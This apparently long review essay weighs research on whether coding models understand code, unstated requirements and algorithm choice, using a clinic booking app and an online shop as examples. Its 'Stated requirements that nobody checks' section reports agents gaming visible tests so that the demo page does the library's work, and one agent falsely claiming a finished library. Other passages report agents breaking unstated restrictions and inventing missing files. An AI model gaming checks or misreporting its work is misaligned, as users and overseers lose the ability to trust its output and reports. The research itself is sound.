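*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) summarises several later studies of models trained on ordinary code. A 2025 study found parts of a network that carry information about the types of variables in three programming languages. A 2026 study found that the middle layers represent code in a way that depends less on its programming language. A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Stronger evidence comes from a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues, who fixed the strength of certain internal features. In selected examples, this made the model write insecure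 code or report bugs that didn't exist.

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) notes that this field has no agreed correct answers for checking explanations of a model's behaviour. The findings also mostly concern what code does and what kinds of data it handles, not why it was designed that way.

### Predicting what a program will do

Researchers can also give models a version of Bender and Koller's Java test, usually in Python. They show the model a program and an input, and ask for the output without letting it run any code. The standard benchmark, CRUXEval, has 800 functions of 3 to 13 lines, and the best models of late 2025 got about 99% of them right.

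*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) checked how well such scores hold up by testing 14 models on 684 of the functions, each with its original input and ten altered ones. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, fell from 99% on the original inputs to 80% on the altered ones, and got every input right for only 56% of the functions. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% and got every input right for 97% of the functions. When the researchers gave the variables misleading names, GPT-5.2 dropped to 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98%.

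GPT-5.2's weakness may be due more to the researchers' prompt than to the model's ability. It predicted the right error for only 15% of the inputs that made the program crash, but for 81% when the prompt mentioned that errors were possible. However, combining that prompt with advice to keep track of data types reduced its score on the original, error-free inputs from 99% to 76%, about the same as its score on the altered inputs. Perhaps it had seen the benchmark's questions in their usual wording during training. Spiess and colleagues also used each model's default settings, which may have limited GPT-5.2's reasoning.

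Reasoning, which here means writing out intermediate steps before answering, makes a large difference. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested models from 2026 on 400 cases, mostly difficult contest programs. The models had to predict the final output for two inputs, one that led to a short run and one that led to a longer run. They also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it.

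| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The first four rows are for models with high reasoning settings. In one program, the short run repeats a loop 5 times and the long run 1,002 times. The longer inputs also changed which parts of the code ran and how large the numbers were, so length may not be the only reason for the lower scores. The models did worst on a routine from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, where GPT-5.6 Sol answered 6 of 120 questions correctly and the other models answered none correctly.

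A human programmer without a computer would also struggle to trace a loop through a thousand iterations, but would still understand the program. In practice, both the programmer and a coding agent would run the program. These results matter more when nobody can run the code first, such as when an agent compares two designs before building either.

Getting better at predicting what each line of code does doesn't necessarily make a model better at finding and fixing faults in a large project. In a comparison of small models in *CWM*, adding records of running programs to the training data raised accuracy on CRUXEval, a test of predicting execution, from 44.6% to 73.9%. But the share of real GitHub issues the model could resolve on SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding records of agents at work raised it to 22.1%. Larger models might behave differently.

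*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examines the errors of Meta's full-size model. The model made no mistakes on 70 test programs that nested five operations on non-text data, such as numbers and lists, but it was right only 25% of the time when the five operations were on text. Rahmani attributes this to the way models split text into fragments. The characters "-." form a single fragment on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they fall into different fragments, so the model fails to find them. A person who handled the other operations so well would probably not miss these characters, which are plainly visible.

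*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) cites a study with a similar mismatch. Leading models nearly matched specialised verification tools in classifying whether programs eventually stop, but often couldn't produce proofs that would pass an automated check. A correct answer from a model may therefore be weaker evidence of understanding than the same answer from a person.

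### Correct definitions and wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams designed for people may not show whether a model understands a concept. An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but that is enough for people because they misunderstand things in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions can expose it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can pass the exam without having grasped the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

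"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met set conditions, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

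None of the concepts came from programming, and the models are now old. The study also had no human comparison group, although the researchers thought people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. So we can't infer from its failure rates how often a current agent misapplies a concept in software design.

But the warning about exams still applies to a shop owner who tries to check an agent by asking it questions. Suppose the agent explains perfectly why the ledger mustn't count a message twice. If an experienced engineer gave this explanation, it would be good evidence that the engineer's code handles repeated messages. With a model, someone first has to check whether models that explain a problem well also write code that handles it.

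### Reliable performance without understanding

Many engineers would reply, roughly as Goedecke does, that inner understanding doesn't matter as long as the tool performs reliably. Understanding is different from reliability, since a pocket calculator is reliable without understanding arithmetic, and an engineer who understands payments well can still make mistakes when tired. Someone who only wants the shop's accounts to be right has good reason to care more about reliability.

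This reply avoids the grounding objection, but it needs its own evidence. People trust a calculator because they know which sums it can do, and its makers can explain why it gets them all right. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model that designs software. Its supporters have to rely on its record, so they must show that its performance holds in cases unlike those it was tested on.

A high test score isn't enough to show that a model understands code. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind. That score doesn't show whether it can do anything else with the same concepts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on the original CRUXEval inputs, but Gemini 3 Pro was much more dependable when the inputs were altered. Its result shows that a model can pass this kind of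 check, although the altered inputs were only small variations on short functions.

If evidence about a model's internal workings shows that it tracks what a program does, rather than only recalling similar programs, there is more reason to expect it to cope with an unfamiliar program, but someone still has to check the results.

With a design decision, the untested cases may be very different from the tested ones. An agent might show the owner that a test payment reaches the ledger correctly, but to rely on the design, the owner also needs evidence about what happens when the ledger goes down halfway through a sale or the same message arrives twice on the busiest day of the year.

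## Whether a model can know what the software is for

A model could correctly predict what every line of the shop's payment code does and still not know whether the owner minds if the accounts are a few minutes out of date. So the sceptic's claim that models don't understand requirements needs evidence separate from any about how well they understand code.

### Stated, unstated and undiscovered requirements

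A clinic might ask a coding agent for "an app to book appointments". The stated requirement is that patients can book. An unstated requirement is one somebody at the clinic knows but hasn't mentioned, for example that receptionists mustn't see why a patient is coming. An undiscovered requirement is one nobody has thought of yet. For example, the staff may not realise they need a way to move thirty bookings at once until a doctor falls ill.

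The choice of design depends most on requirements that the request leaves out. Stated requirements tend to be features, which many designs can provide equally well. The designs differ mostly in their quality attributes, which people outside engineering seldom mention until something goes wrong. Requirements missed at the start turn up later as change requests, and the original structure largely determines how much work each change takes.

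An agent has to fill those gaps with premises. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026), which builds on a 1997 argument by Zave and Jackson, treats an implementation as meeting a requirement only under certain premises, which may be the agent's own conclusions rather than anything the user wrote. For example, a single table that all staff can read meets the requirement "staff can manage bookings" on the premise that a booking reveals nothing sensitive. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) warns that an agent's ease with natural language can hide unresolved issues of this kind. If five words are enough to get a working app, the clinic may never notice that the agent supplied a premise.

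An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that AI tools can't know enough about an organisation to decide its software architecture. It says language models are extremely good at "how" questions, such as how to split a long list into pages, but architecture consists of "should" questions. The answers to those depend on facts that appear in no training data, for example that the operations team has three people, that the finance chief has just frozen cloud spending, or that a reorganisation has demoralised the payments team. According to the article, a model can list the trade-offs but can't weigh them, because how much each one matters depends on the organisation.

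The article ends with an advertisement for its authors' architecture course, but it is plainly right about where such facts are found. The point concerns a model's information rather than its ability, since an experienced architect wouldn't know these facts on the first day at the clinic either. A model also has some information to start from, because the word "clinic" alone suggests health data and privacy law.

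### One request from three clinics

Three imaginary clinics could send the same request and need quite different designs.

| The clinic, and what it didn't mention | Storage | Access | Questions that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physiotherapist who works alone. A booking is a name, a phone number and a time. Nobody can look after a server. | One table in a hosted database that refuses double bookings and makes its own backups | The physiotherapist sees everything, and patients see their own bookings | Who will look after the app? What do you write down when someone books? |
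| A sexual-health clinic. A receptionist once looked up a neighbour, and the regulator now expects the clinic to show who has viewed each record. | Names and reasons for visits in separate encrypted stores, plus a log that nobody can edit | Receptionists see names and times, only the treating clinician sees reasons, and the log records every view | Would it harm a patient if someone learned of the visit? Has anyone looked at a record they shouldn't have? |
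| A group of six clinics. Telephone staff will go on booking in an existing patient-record system, and two rural sites often lose their connection. | No separate store of appointments. The app uses the existing diary, and each rural site keeps a local copy and some slots that only it can fill | Staff use their existing accounts and see their own site's bookings | Where do you record appointments now, and will that continue? What happens at the desk when the internet is down? |

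All three designs would pass the same demonstration, in which a patient picks a time and the clinic sees the booking. But if the sexual-health clinic got the physiotherapist's design, any receptionist could browse the list of patients. The clinic could add an access log a year later, but it would never find out who had looked during that year. If the group of clinics got the physiotherapist's design, it would have two diaries and would sometimes book two patients into the same slot.

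The strictest design isn't a safe default either. The physiotherapist would have to manage unnecessary encryption keys and an unnecessary audit log, and might lock everyone out of the bookings by losing a key. A model could guess from general knowledge that a sexual-health clinic needs more privacy, if told what kind of clinic it is, but it couldn't guess that a group of clinics has an old diary that the telephone staff intend to keep.

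### Whether agents notice that something is missing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a model reduce 500 real issues from software projects to vague summaries. A coding agent received each summary, while a second model played the user and could answer questions from the full text. The agents almost never asked questions unless their instructions encouraged it. When required to ask, they solved up to 74% more of the vague issues than they did without that requirement, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full versions.

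The agents were worse at recognizing when they needed to ask a question. The researchers mixed vague and complete issues and told the agents that asking was critical to success. Claude Sonnet 4 still failed to ask about 18% of the vague ones, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked about any.

Those gaps were visible from the start, but *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) was designed so that agents would usually find its gaps only while working. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, but the task doesn't define "quick". On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had just the task description. These gaps resemble undiscovered requirements, except that somebody already knew the answer. The models of early 2026 solved 75–89% of the tasks within three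 attempts when they had all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask for it.

Newer models are far better at telling when to ask, so it is no longer true that models in general can't do it. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking in early December 2026, GPT-5.4 scores 9.7 out of 100, GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.7. Trinh and colleagues had also shown that a fairly small model gets better at asking if its training rewards well-aimed questions.

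But the agents in these tests were told that help was available. The HiL-Bench instructions mention a knowledgeable colleague, and those in *LHAW* (2026) include a warning that the task may be missing critical information. A clinic manager wouldn't think to add such a warning, but the tool's maker could build one in.

How well an agent does also depends on which information is missing from its instructions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions, and recorded 20,160 runs by five models in four agent programs. With full instructions, agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and almost always kept to its rules. When the instructions left out the goal, agents finished the task in only 13.8% of runs. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which data the agent mustn't open,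 agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs but kept to the restriction in only 4.7%, and no run both finished the task and kept to the restriction.

An agent can hardly obey a rule it has never been told, and the researchers had deliberately provided tools that would break the rules. But an agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, while an agent without a restriction can finish the task. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised their success rate by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only about 3 where a restriction was missing. Rules about who may see a patient's reason for visiting are restrictions, so an agent could easily build the whole booking app without noticing they were missing.

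### What agents do without a needed fact

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) defines "coherence debt" as the number of facts an agent needs for an edit that are neither in the recent text in front of it nor among what the model learned in training. If C is the set of facts the edit needs, R the facts in the recent text and K the facts the model already knows, the debt is |C \ (R ∪ K)|.

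Researchers invented four software libraries, so that models could not have learned the rules in training, and asked models to update code from version 1 to version 2 without the rules in the prompt. In 154 attempts, no model met any of the 12 requirements. When the prompt included the rules and source files, 299 of 300 attempts met at least nine requirements, and 213 met all 12.

The researchers also used Pydantic, a real and widely used library that the models largely knew from training. When the models worked from memory, most attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library, 66 of 70 attempts, spread across seven model families, passed an identical set of 24. The models had learned much the same public knowledge in training, and it was insufficient for the same tests. General knowledge about clinics is likely to have similar limits, because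 it covers what clinics have in common but not what is specific to one of them.

In another experiment, agents worked on eight groups of files. Each group had four tests and depended on a random value stored in one file. When the researchers removed the values for two, four, six or eight groups, the typical number of passed tests fell from 32 to 24, 16, 8 and 0. Agents typically failed the tests that depended on the missing values and passed the rest. Some agents consumed more than ten times as much text as others, but this didn't help. It also made no difference where a value appeared, even when it was 128,000 characters away from the edit.

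When all eight values were missing, agents reported being blocked in 17 of 46 trials, and how often they reported it depended almost entirely on the model. Claude Opus reported being blocked in 8 of 8 trials, Claude Fable in 6, Claude Sonnet in 2 and Claude Haiku in 1. GPT-5 (8 trials) and GLM-5.2 (6 trials) never reported being blocked and produced confident but wrong code each time. Haiku invented the missing files in 3 of its trials.

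These numbers are small and come from an artificial task, and each model ran in only one agent program. On real projects, the researchers' measure of what an agent had recently read predicted success no better than chance, perhaps because the models already knew those projects. The task was also easier than the clinic's in one respect, because the code referred to a value that was plainly absent. The clinic's project starts empty, so it contains no code that could alert a model to the receptionist who once looked up a neighbour.

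### Stated requirements that nobody checks

An agent may also fail to deliver something the user did ask for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table component for web pages in a different framework. The written task required a reusable library and explicitly ruled out a demonstration with everything built into it. The researchers ran 222 tests of the table's behaviour on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

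In six runs the agents had no access to these tests. They built real libraries, but these passed only 148 to 189 of the tests. In twelve other runs the agents could run the tests as they worked, though they couldn't read them. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, the demonstration page did some of the library's work, such as sorting or selecting rows, and the corresponding part of the library was unused or missing. In one of them, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In another, the agent reported that the table was finished, although it had written a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

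The study covers only one task and 18 runs. GPT-5.5 neglected the library in five of its six runs with the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 in two of six, and never when the instructions warned against treating the tests as the goal. But the study shows that telling an agent a requirement may not be enough. The sexual-health clinic's manager might ask for a log of who viewed each record, then try some bookings and see that they work, but would be unlikely to discover that the code includes the log and never writes to it.

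### Supplying the missing facts

Defenders of the tools can reasonably reply to the O'Reilly article that the clinic can provide the missing context. Mohammadi and colleagues' results strongly support this, since the same models went from meeting no requirements to meeting most of them once they had the rules. An agent with access to the clinic's existing systems can also look up many facts itself. It might find the old diary, but it would not learn from those systems whether the telephone staff plan to keep using it.

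The context supplied to a model must also be correct. Mohammadi and colleagues gave agents a written standard that contradicted the working code in the same project, for example on whether recorded times should include a time zone. The agents followed the document in all 39 trials, even when it prescribed the worse practice. In a further comparison, agents with a correct standard wrote 100% of the disputed code the better way, compared with 33% for agents with no written standard and only the existing code to learn from, and 0% for agents with an outdated standard. A clinic that wrote "reception may see all bookings" and did not revise it after the incident with the neighbour could be worse off than one that had written nothing.

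Another reply is that human developers guess too. Jahić (2026) concedes this in *The contextual gap in GenAI for software engineering*, though he argues that people must define what a system is for. He also points out that a model can't know what the people commissioning software want if they don't know themselves, which is equally true of a human developer. The experiments above compare models with one another, not with people given the same vague request, so they don't show that a human would have done better.

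Human developers have more chances than a model to learn what the software is for, because they may spend months on a project and pick up details in casual conversation. The O'Reilly article adds that when a questionable design took months to build, somebody usually noticed partway through, but an agent may finish before anyone has had time to object.

An agent working unattended can't get its questions answered as they come up. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), the agent continues on a provisional assumption and leaves the question for a person to answer after the run. Questions still open when a run starts are ones nobody foresaw, and at worst, a wrong assumption means discarding the work that depends on it. This is reasonable as long as somebody answers the questions before patients start using the app.

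The agent could also interview the user before it starts. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, tested this on 341 requests for games, small apps and websites. The average request was about ten words long and stood for 193 separate requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol built the software from the bare request, from a requirements document that it wrote without asking anything, or from one that it wrote after interviewing a simulated user. Higher scores are better:

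| What the agent built | Bare request | Own document, no questions | Document after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Writing the requirements down helped even without an interview, presumably because the model inferred some of what that kind of software usually needs. Adding an interview helped further in every case.

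### Whether a non-expert knows which facts matter

How much an interview helps depends on who is answering. Chen and colleagues simulated experts who answer precisely, users who describe their needs vaguely, and users who keep changing their minds. Averaged over six models, 45% of questions to the experts uncovered at least one requirement, compared with 18% of questions to the vague users. The resulting documents scored 0.61 with the experts and 0.43 with the vague users, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 means that a document covers every requirement correctly.

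This probably understates the difficulty for the clinic. Every simulated user had the complete list of requirements to answer from, and the researchers modelled the vague users on software developers who use coding agents. A clinic manager has no such list. The manager knows about the incident with the receptionist and the neighbour, but may not realise that it has anything to do with how a database stores names. An agent may know that such incidents affect storage without knowing that one happened.

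A good question can combine the model's expertise with the user's knowledge of what the software is for. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) compared questions whose answers were in the full description of a software problem with those whose answers weren't. The answerable ones tended to be about behaviour a user can observe, rather than the program's internal state. A manager can't say whether the clinic needs a log that nobody can edit, but can say what the clinic would have to prove if a patient complained that someone had looked up their visit. The manager only has to know the clinic, because the model supplies the expertise. This weakens the sceptic's third premise, that a user without expertise can't supply the understanding a design needs.

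Interviewing the user reveals a requirement only if the agent raises the subject. The team of design agents in *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written requirements specification, so somebody has already decided which facts matter. The six practitioners interviewed for that paper still wanted people to check the requirements and the trade-offs. An expert reading an interviewing agent's questions could see that none of them concerned who may view a record. A manager without that expertise would have to judge by whether the interview felt thorough, which is a poor guide. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after two or three rounds of questions with every kind of user. GPT-5.6 Sol typically continued for 14 or 15 rounds with the vague users, but only 8% of its questions to them uncovered a requirement.

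## Whether models choose the right algorithms

Even if an agent knows what a shop or a clinic needs, it still has to find a method that does the job quickly enough. The sceptic's first premise is that this takes an understanding of algorithms, and the second is that models lack it. But inventing algorithms, knowing the standard ones, and putting the right one in the right place in a large program without being told to are different abilities, and someone can be good at one without being good at the others. The evidence against the sceptic is overwhelming for invention, fairly good for textbook knowledge, and much weaker for choosing an algorithm unprompted, which is what a shop owner depends on.

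### Inventing new algorithms

Computer scientists compare algorithms by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. If an algorithm takes about n log n steps, it takes about 20 million steps on an input of a million items, because the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results produced by one of its models. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists the ones that matter most to theoretical computer science. They include faster algorithms for two very common tasks. One is the Fourier transform, which turns a series of measurements, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of the frequencies it contains. The other is multiplying very long whole numbers. The best previous methods for both took about n log n steps on an input of length n, and the new ones take slightly fewer.

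The two tasks are related because the fast way to multiply long numbers uses a Fourier transform. In *What AI math is like*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) works through 1234 × 5678. The method treats each number as a list of digits, transforms both lists, and multiplies them position by position. Transforming the result back gives the list 0, 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32. Each entry is a sum of products of digits (16, for example, is 1 × 6 + 2 × 5), and carrying the tens to the left gives the answer, 7,006,652.

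The first improvements were tiny. Cook (2026) explains in *Faster Fourier Transform* that the new algorithm lowered the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, that saves about three steps in every ten trillion, even if each step takes no longer than before. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, puts the reduction for multiplication at about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. Cook called the Fourier result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now", but thought the improvement might grow.

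On 24 November, OpenAI proved that computing the Fourier transform of n values needs about n times the square root of log n operations, and that this many are enough, apart from an arbitrarily small extra power of the logarithm. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that the proof counts each weighted sum of two earlier values as one operation. The proof checker Lean has verified both parts of the result. On the same day, OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^(9/4). *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) traces the question of this growth rate back to the late 1960s.

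The November results also included a new algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits when the quantity being optimized and the limits are all weighted sums. A chain of shops could use linear programming to find the cheapest way to supply each branch from several warehouses. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that with the earlier efficient methods, the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is "strongly polynomial", which means the number of operations is at most a polynomial in the number of variables and limits, however long the numbers are. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports both this algorithm and an efficient method for finding the best strategy in a class of games of chance.

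None of this means existing programs will run faster. For a million samples, Maier calculates that the November result could reduce the work of computing the Fourier transform by a factor of at most four to five, before counting the work within each step. The theory also ignores the time spent moving data around in memory, which takes up most of the time in real implementations. Buterin describes most of the new algorithms as "galactic", meaning that they are only faster for inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. Huiberts points out that the usual theoretical description of the simplex method, a classic way to solve linear programming problems, also leaves out many practical tricks that working programs rely on.

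The results are still strong evidence that models can do more than repeat algorithms from their training data. The October results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Lean accepted the proof before any human had understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages that Aaronson quotes in "The Mathocalypse", she says that the model's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" and that she couldn't read the paper without AI help.

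A shop owner can't infer much from this about a coding agent, though. Fortnow (2026) notes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that the October results came from an unreleased model. More importantly, Aaronson describes the field that AI has overturned as one of "crisply-stated problems". The problem stated which quantity the model had to reduce. A coding agent building an online shop gets a request for a page of past orders, and nobody tells it that the page contains an algorithmic problem.

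### Knowing the standard algorithms

Ordinary software usually needs only sorting, searching and a few other well-studied algorithms. Textbooks describe these at length, so they appear many times in a model's training data.

*building sqlite with a small swarm* describes how Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote a database engine modelled on SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. The engine has about 19,000 lines of code and includes most of what a database textbook would recommend. It stores records in B+ trees, which keep them in order so that a search can skip most of the table. It also has a write-ahead log, which records each change before making it so that the database can recover from a crash, and a planner, which uses statistics about the data to choose how to run a query.

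The models also wrote 282 tests, all of which the engine passes. Its developer didn't run SQLite's official tests because they expected the engine to fail them. A commenter quickly found a wrong answer. In SQL, the language of database queries, joining a missing value to the word "hello" should give a missing value, but the engine returned "NULLhello". This mistake concerns the rules of SQL rather than algorithms, and the project still shows that models can write the standard parts of a database. But a list of parts doesn't show whether the engine uses them when it should, because an engine can contain a working tree and still answer queries without using it.

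### Finding one row among a million

In March 2026, the article *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code.* examined a model's rewrite of SQLite in the programming language Rust, which ran to more than half a million lines. In its test, finding a row by its key, one of the simplest things a database does, took the rewrite about 20,000 times as long as SQLite.

To see what went wrong, it helps to know how SQLite finds rows. SQLite's *Clustered Indexes and the WITHOUT ROWID Optimization* explains that by default every row has a special column, usually called the "rowid", that uniquely identifies it. SQLite keeps a table's rows in a tree sorted by this number. Programmers usually give the key a name of their own, such as "id", and if they declare it as a whole-number primary key, SQLite treats "id" as another name for the rowid. Suppose the shop's program asks for the order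 whose id is 742,310:

1. The database reads the query and sees a condition on the column "id".
2. The planner checks whether there is a quick way to find rows by that column. SQLite's planner recognises that "id" is the rowid under another name.
3. SQLite therefore searches the tree and goes almost directly to the row.
4. The rewrite's planner recognised the rowid only by its built-in names, such as "rowid". It didn't recognise "id", so it found no quick way.
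5. The rewrite therefore read through the table row by row until it had found every match.

In the rewrite, the model had written a working tree search, which was the right algorithm, and a planner meant to choose it. But it had left out the small check that connects them.

Both methods find the right order, but a scan usually needs far more comparisons. In a balanced tree, each comparison rules out about half of the remaining rows, so 20 comparisons are enough to search a million rows (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). A scan that stops at the right row needs about 500,000 comparisons on average, because the row could be anywhere from first to last.

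| Rows in the table | Comparisons in a balanced tree | Average comparisons in a scan | Scan compared with tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 50 | 7 times as many |
| 10,000 | 14 | 5,000 | about 360 times |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 500,000 | 25,000 times |

The table also shows why the fault is easy to miss. A new shop with a hundred orders would notice no difference. At ten million comparisons a second, scanning a million orders takes about a twentieth of a second on average, which is tolerable for a single lookup. But a page that looks up 40 orders would take two seconds, and every other customer's page would need as long on the same processor. A test that checks only whether the right order comes back would miss the slowdown, because the result is correct at every size.

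The scan can't account for the whole slowdown, because the benchmark had only 100 rows. Reading all 100 takes only about 14 times as many comparisons as using the tree, far short of the 20,000-fold slowdown. Most of the delay must have come from work repeated for each query, regardless of the number of rows. The article found, among other waste, that the rewrite rebuilt its description of the database's tables after each committed statement, whereas SQLite does this only when the description has changed. The program was unusually slow in the benchmark, but the missing check that causes the scan is the fault that gets worse as the shop grows.

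One project can't show how often models make such mistakes. People make them too, and a common cause of slow websites is a forgotten index, the extra sorted structure that lets a database search by another column. But the project does show that a model can write an algorithm correctly and still not use it where the same program needs it. Asking an agent about its design is also a poor check, because a model that wrote a correct tree search could presumably explain well why databases need one.

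### Matching expert programmers

Two benchmarks compare agents with programmers who had already made real software faster. *GSO* (2025) took 102 optimisation tasks from the history of ten codebases. An agent received the code and a performance test, and succeeded if its version still worked correctly and came within 5% of the expert's speed-up. The leading agents succeeded in fewer than 5% of the tasks. *SWE-fficiency* (2025) set 498 tasks, each of which involved speeding up a slow piece of work in one of nine widely used libraries for scientific computing and data analysis, including NumPy and pandas. On average, the agents achieved less than 0.15 times the expert's speed-up.

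In both benchmarks, the agents had particular trouble finding the code that caused the delay. They sometimes made a small, superficial improvement where the expert had made a deeper change. Models have improved so much since then that these scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The expert baseline is also demanding, because the benchmarks were built from places where somebody had found a worthwhile improvement, often in a library they knew well. A typical programmer who had never seen the code might not have matched the expert either.

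Such benchmarks still give the agent as much help as before. The agent is told that something is too slow and is given a workload to measure it on, but the model that rewrote SQLite had to notice for itself that finding a row by its key was worth measuring. A current agent might do very well on both benchmarks and still leave a scan in the shop's order page, because it hasn't been told that the page is slow.

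### Who sets the target

Defenders of coding agents can reply that such faults are easy to fix once somebody measures them. A profiler, which records where a program spends its time, would show the rewrite reading row after row instead of searching the tree. The agent could then change the planner and measure again, repeating this until the program was fast enough. SQLite's speed is an obvious target, because anyone can run the same query on both databases.

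This reply is right about the repair, and measurement also makes it much easier to try several designs. Willison (2026) had Claude Code compare five ways of storing tags, such as the topics of a blog post, in SQLite. The test table had 100,000 rows with an average of 6.5 tags each. The two designs with proper indexes found the rows for a given tag in under 1.5 milliseconds. Those that scanned the text of every row were much slower, though they did better than Willison had expected. A scan might be sensible for a small site that will never have many more posts, since it needs no extra tables. The agent ran the comparison, but Willison knew that the design was worth testing and chose what to measure.

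A measured target can also produce a program that is good at only one thing. Luu's *The benchmarkpocalypse* discusses a regex engine (a program that searches text for patterns) produced by running a language model in a loop. It is slower overall than Rust's standard regex library, but can be faster on the particular work it is tuned for. Luu estimates that such specialised work now costs many orders of magnitude less than when a very senior engineer did it for Microsoft's search engine. He thinks it plausible that people will eventually do the same with larger software such as databases. A company that knows exactly which patterns it searches for could benefit a great deal, but one that tunes the engine on unrepresentative examples could end up with something worse than the free library.

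Somebody has to decide what the program should be good at, which often involves a trade-off. An index on customers' names makes it faster to find an order by name, but it takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever a new order arrives. Whether the index is worthwhile depends on how often the staff search by name and how many orders come in at once. Like the clinics' privacy rules, these requirements may be missing from the request.

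A shop owner can't be expected to ask for a tree search, but can probably say how many orders the shop takes in a week and how many years it has to keep them. An agent could turn those answers into a target, fill a test database with a million invented orders and time every page before the owner sees it. The maker of the tool could make this a routine step, and it would catch the scan in the order page without an expert. It would work less well for demands the owner can't foresee, such as a sale that brings in a month's orders in an hour, or a tax inspection that requires searching by a column nobody has searched before. An experienced engineer would ask about such cases because they have caused trouble elsewhere.

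## How models' design choices compare with experts'

Measuring how fast an order page loads shows right away whether it is slow, but an online shop with badly divided components can pass every test for months. Nothing measures the quality of a new design directly, so researchers mostly ask experienced architects to judge it. They have also given models an expert's architecture and checked how well the models build it.

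### Architects' verdicts on models' designs

Software that proposes designs is older than language models. ArchE, an assistant that dates from 2003, used hand-written rules. By 2025, researchers were training language models to write individual design decisions like those in decision records. Newer studies compare models with architects.

Cervantes, Cai and Kazman (2026), in *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design*, compared the decisions models and human architects made on several design problems. The models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with or distrusted the suggestions because the models lacked context and were inconsistent. The researchers conclude that people still have to make the final decision, but models are useful for generating options and as a sounding board.

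Architects also disagree with each other, so differences from their choices don't necessarily mean the models were wrong. Inconsistency is a bigger problem for someone without expertise. If a model might recommend a queue one time and a direct call the next, an architect can weigh both options, but a shop owner who asks once won't know that the model could have recommended the other.

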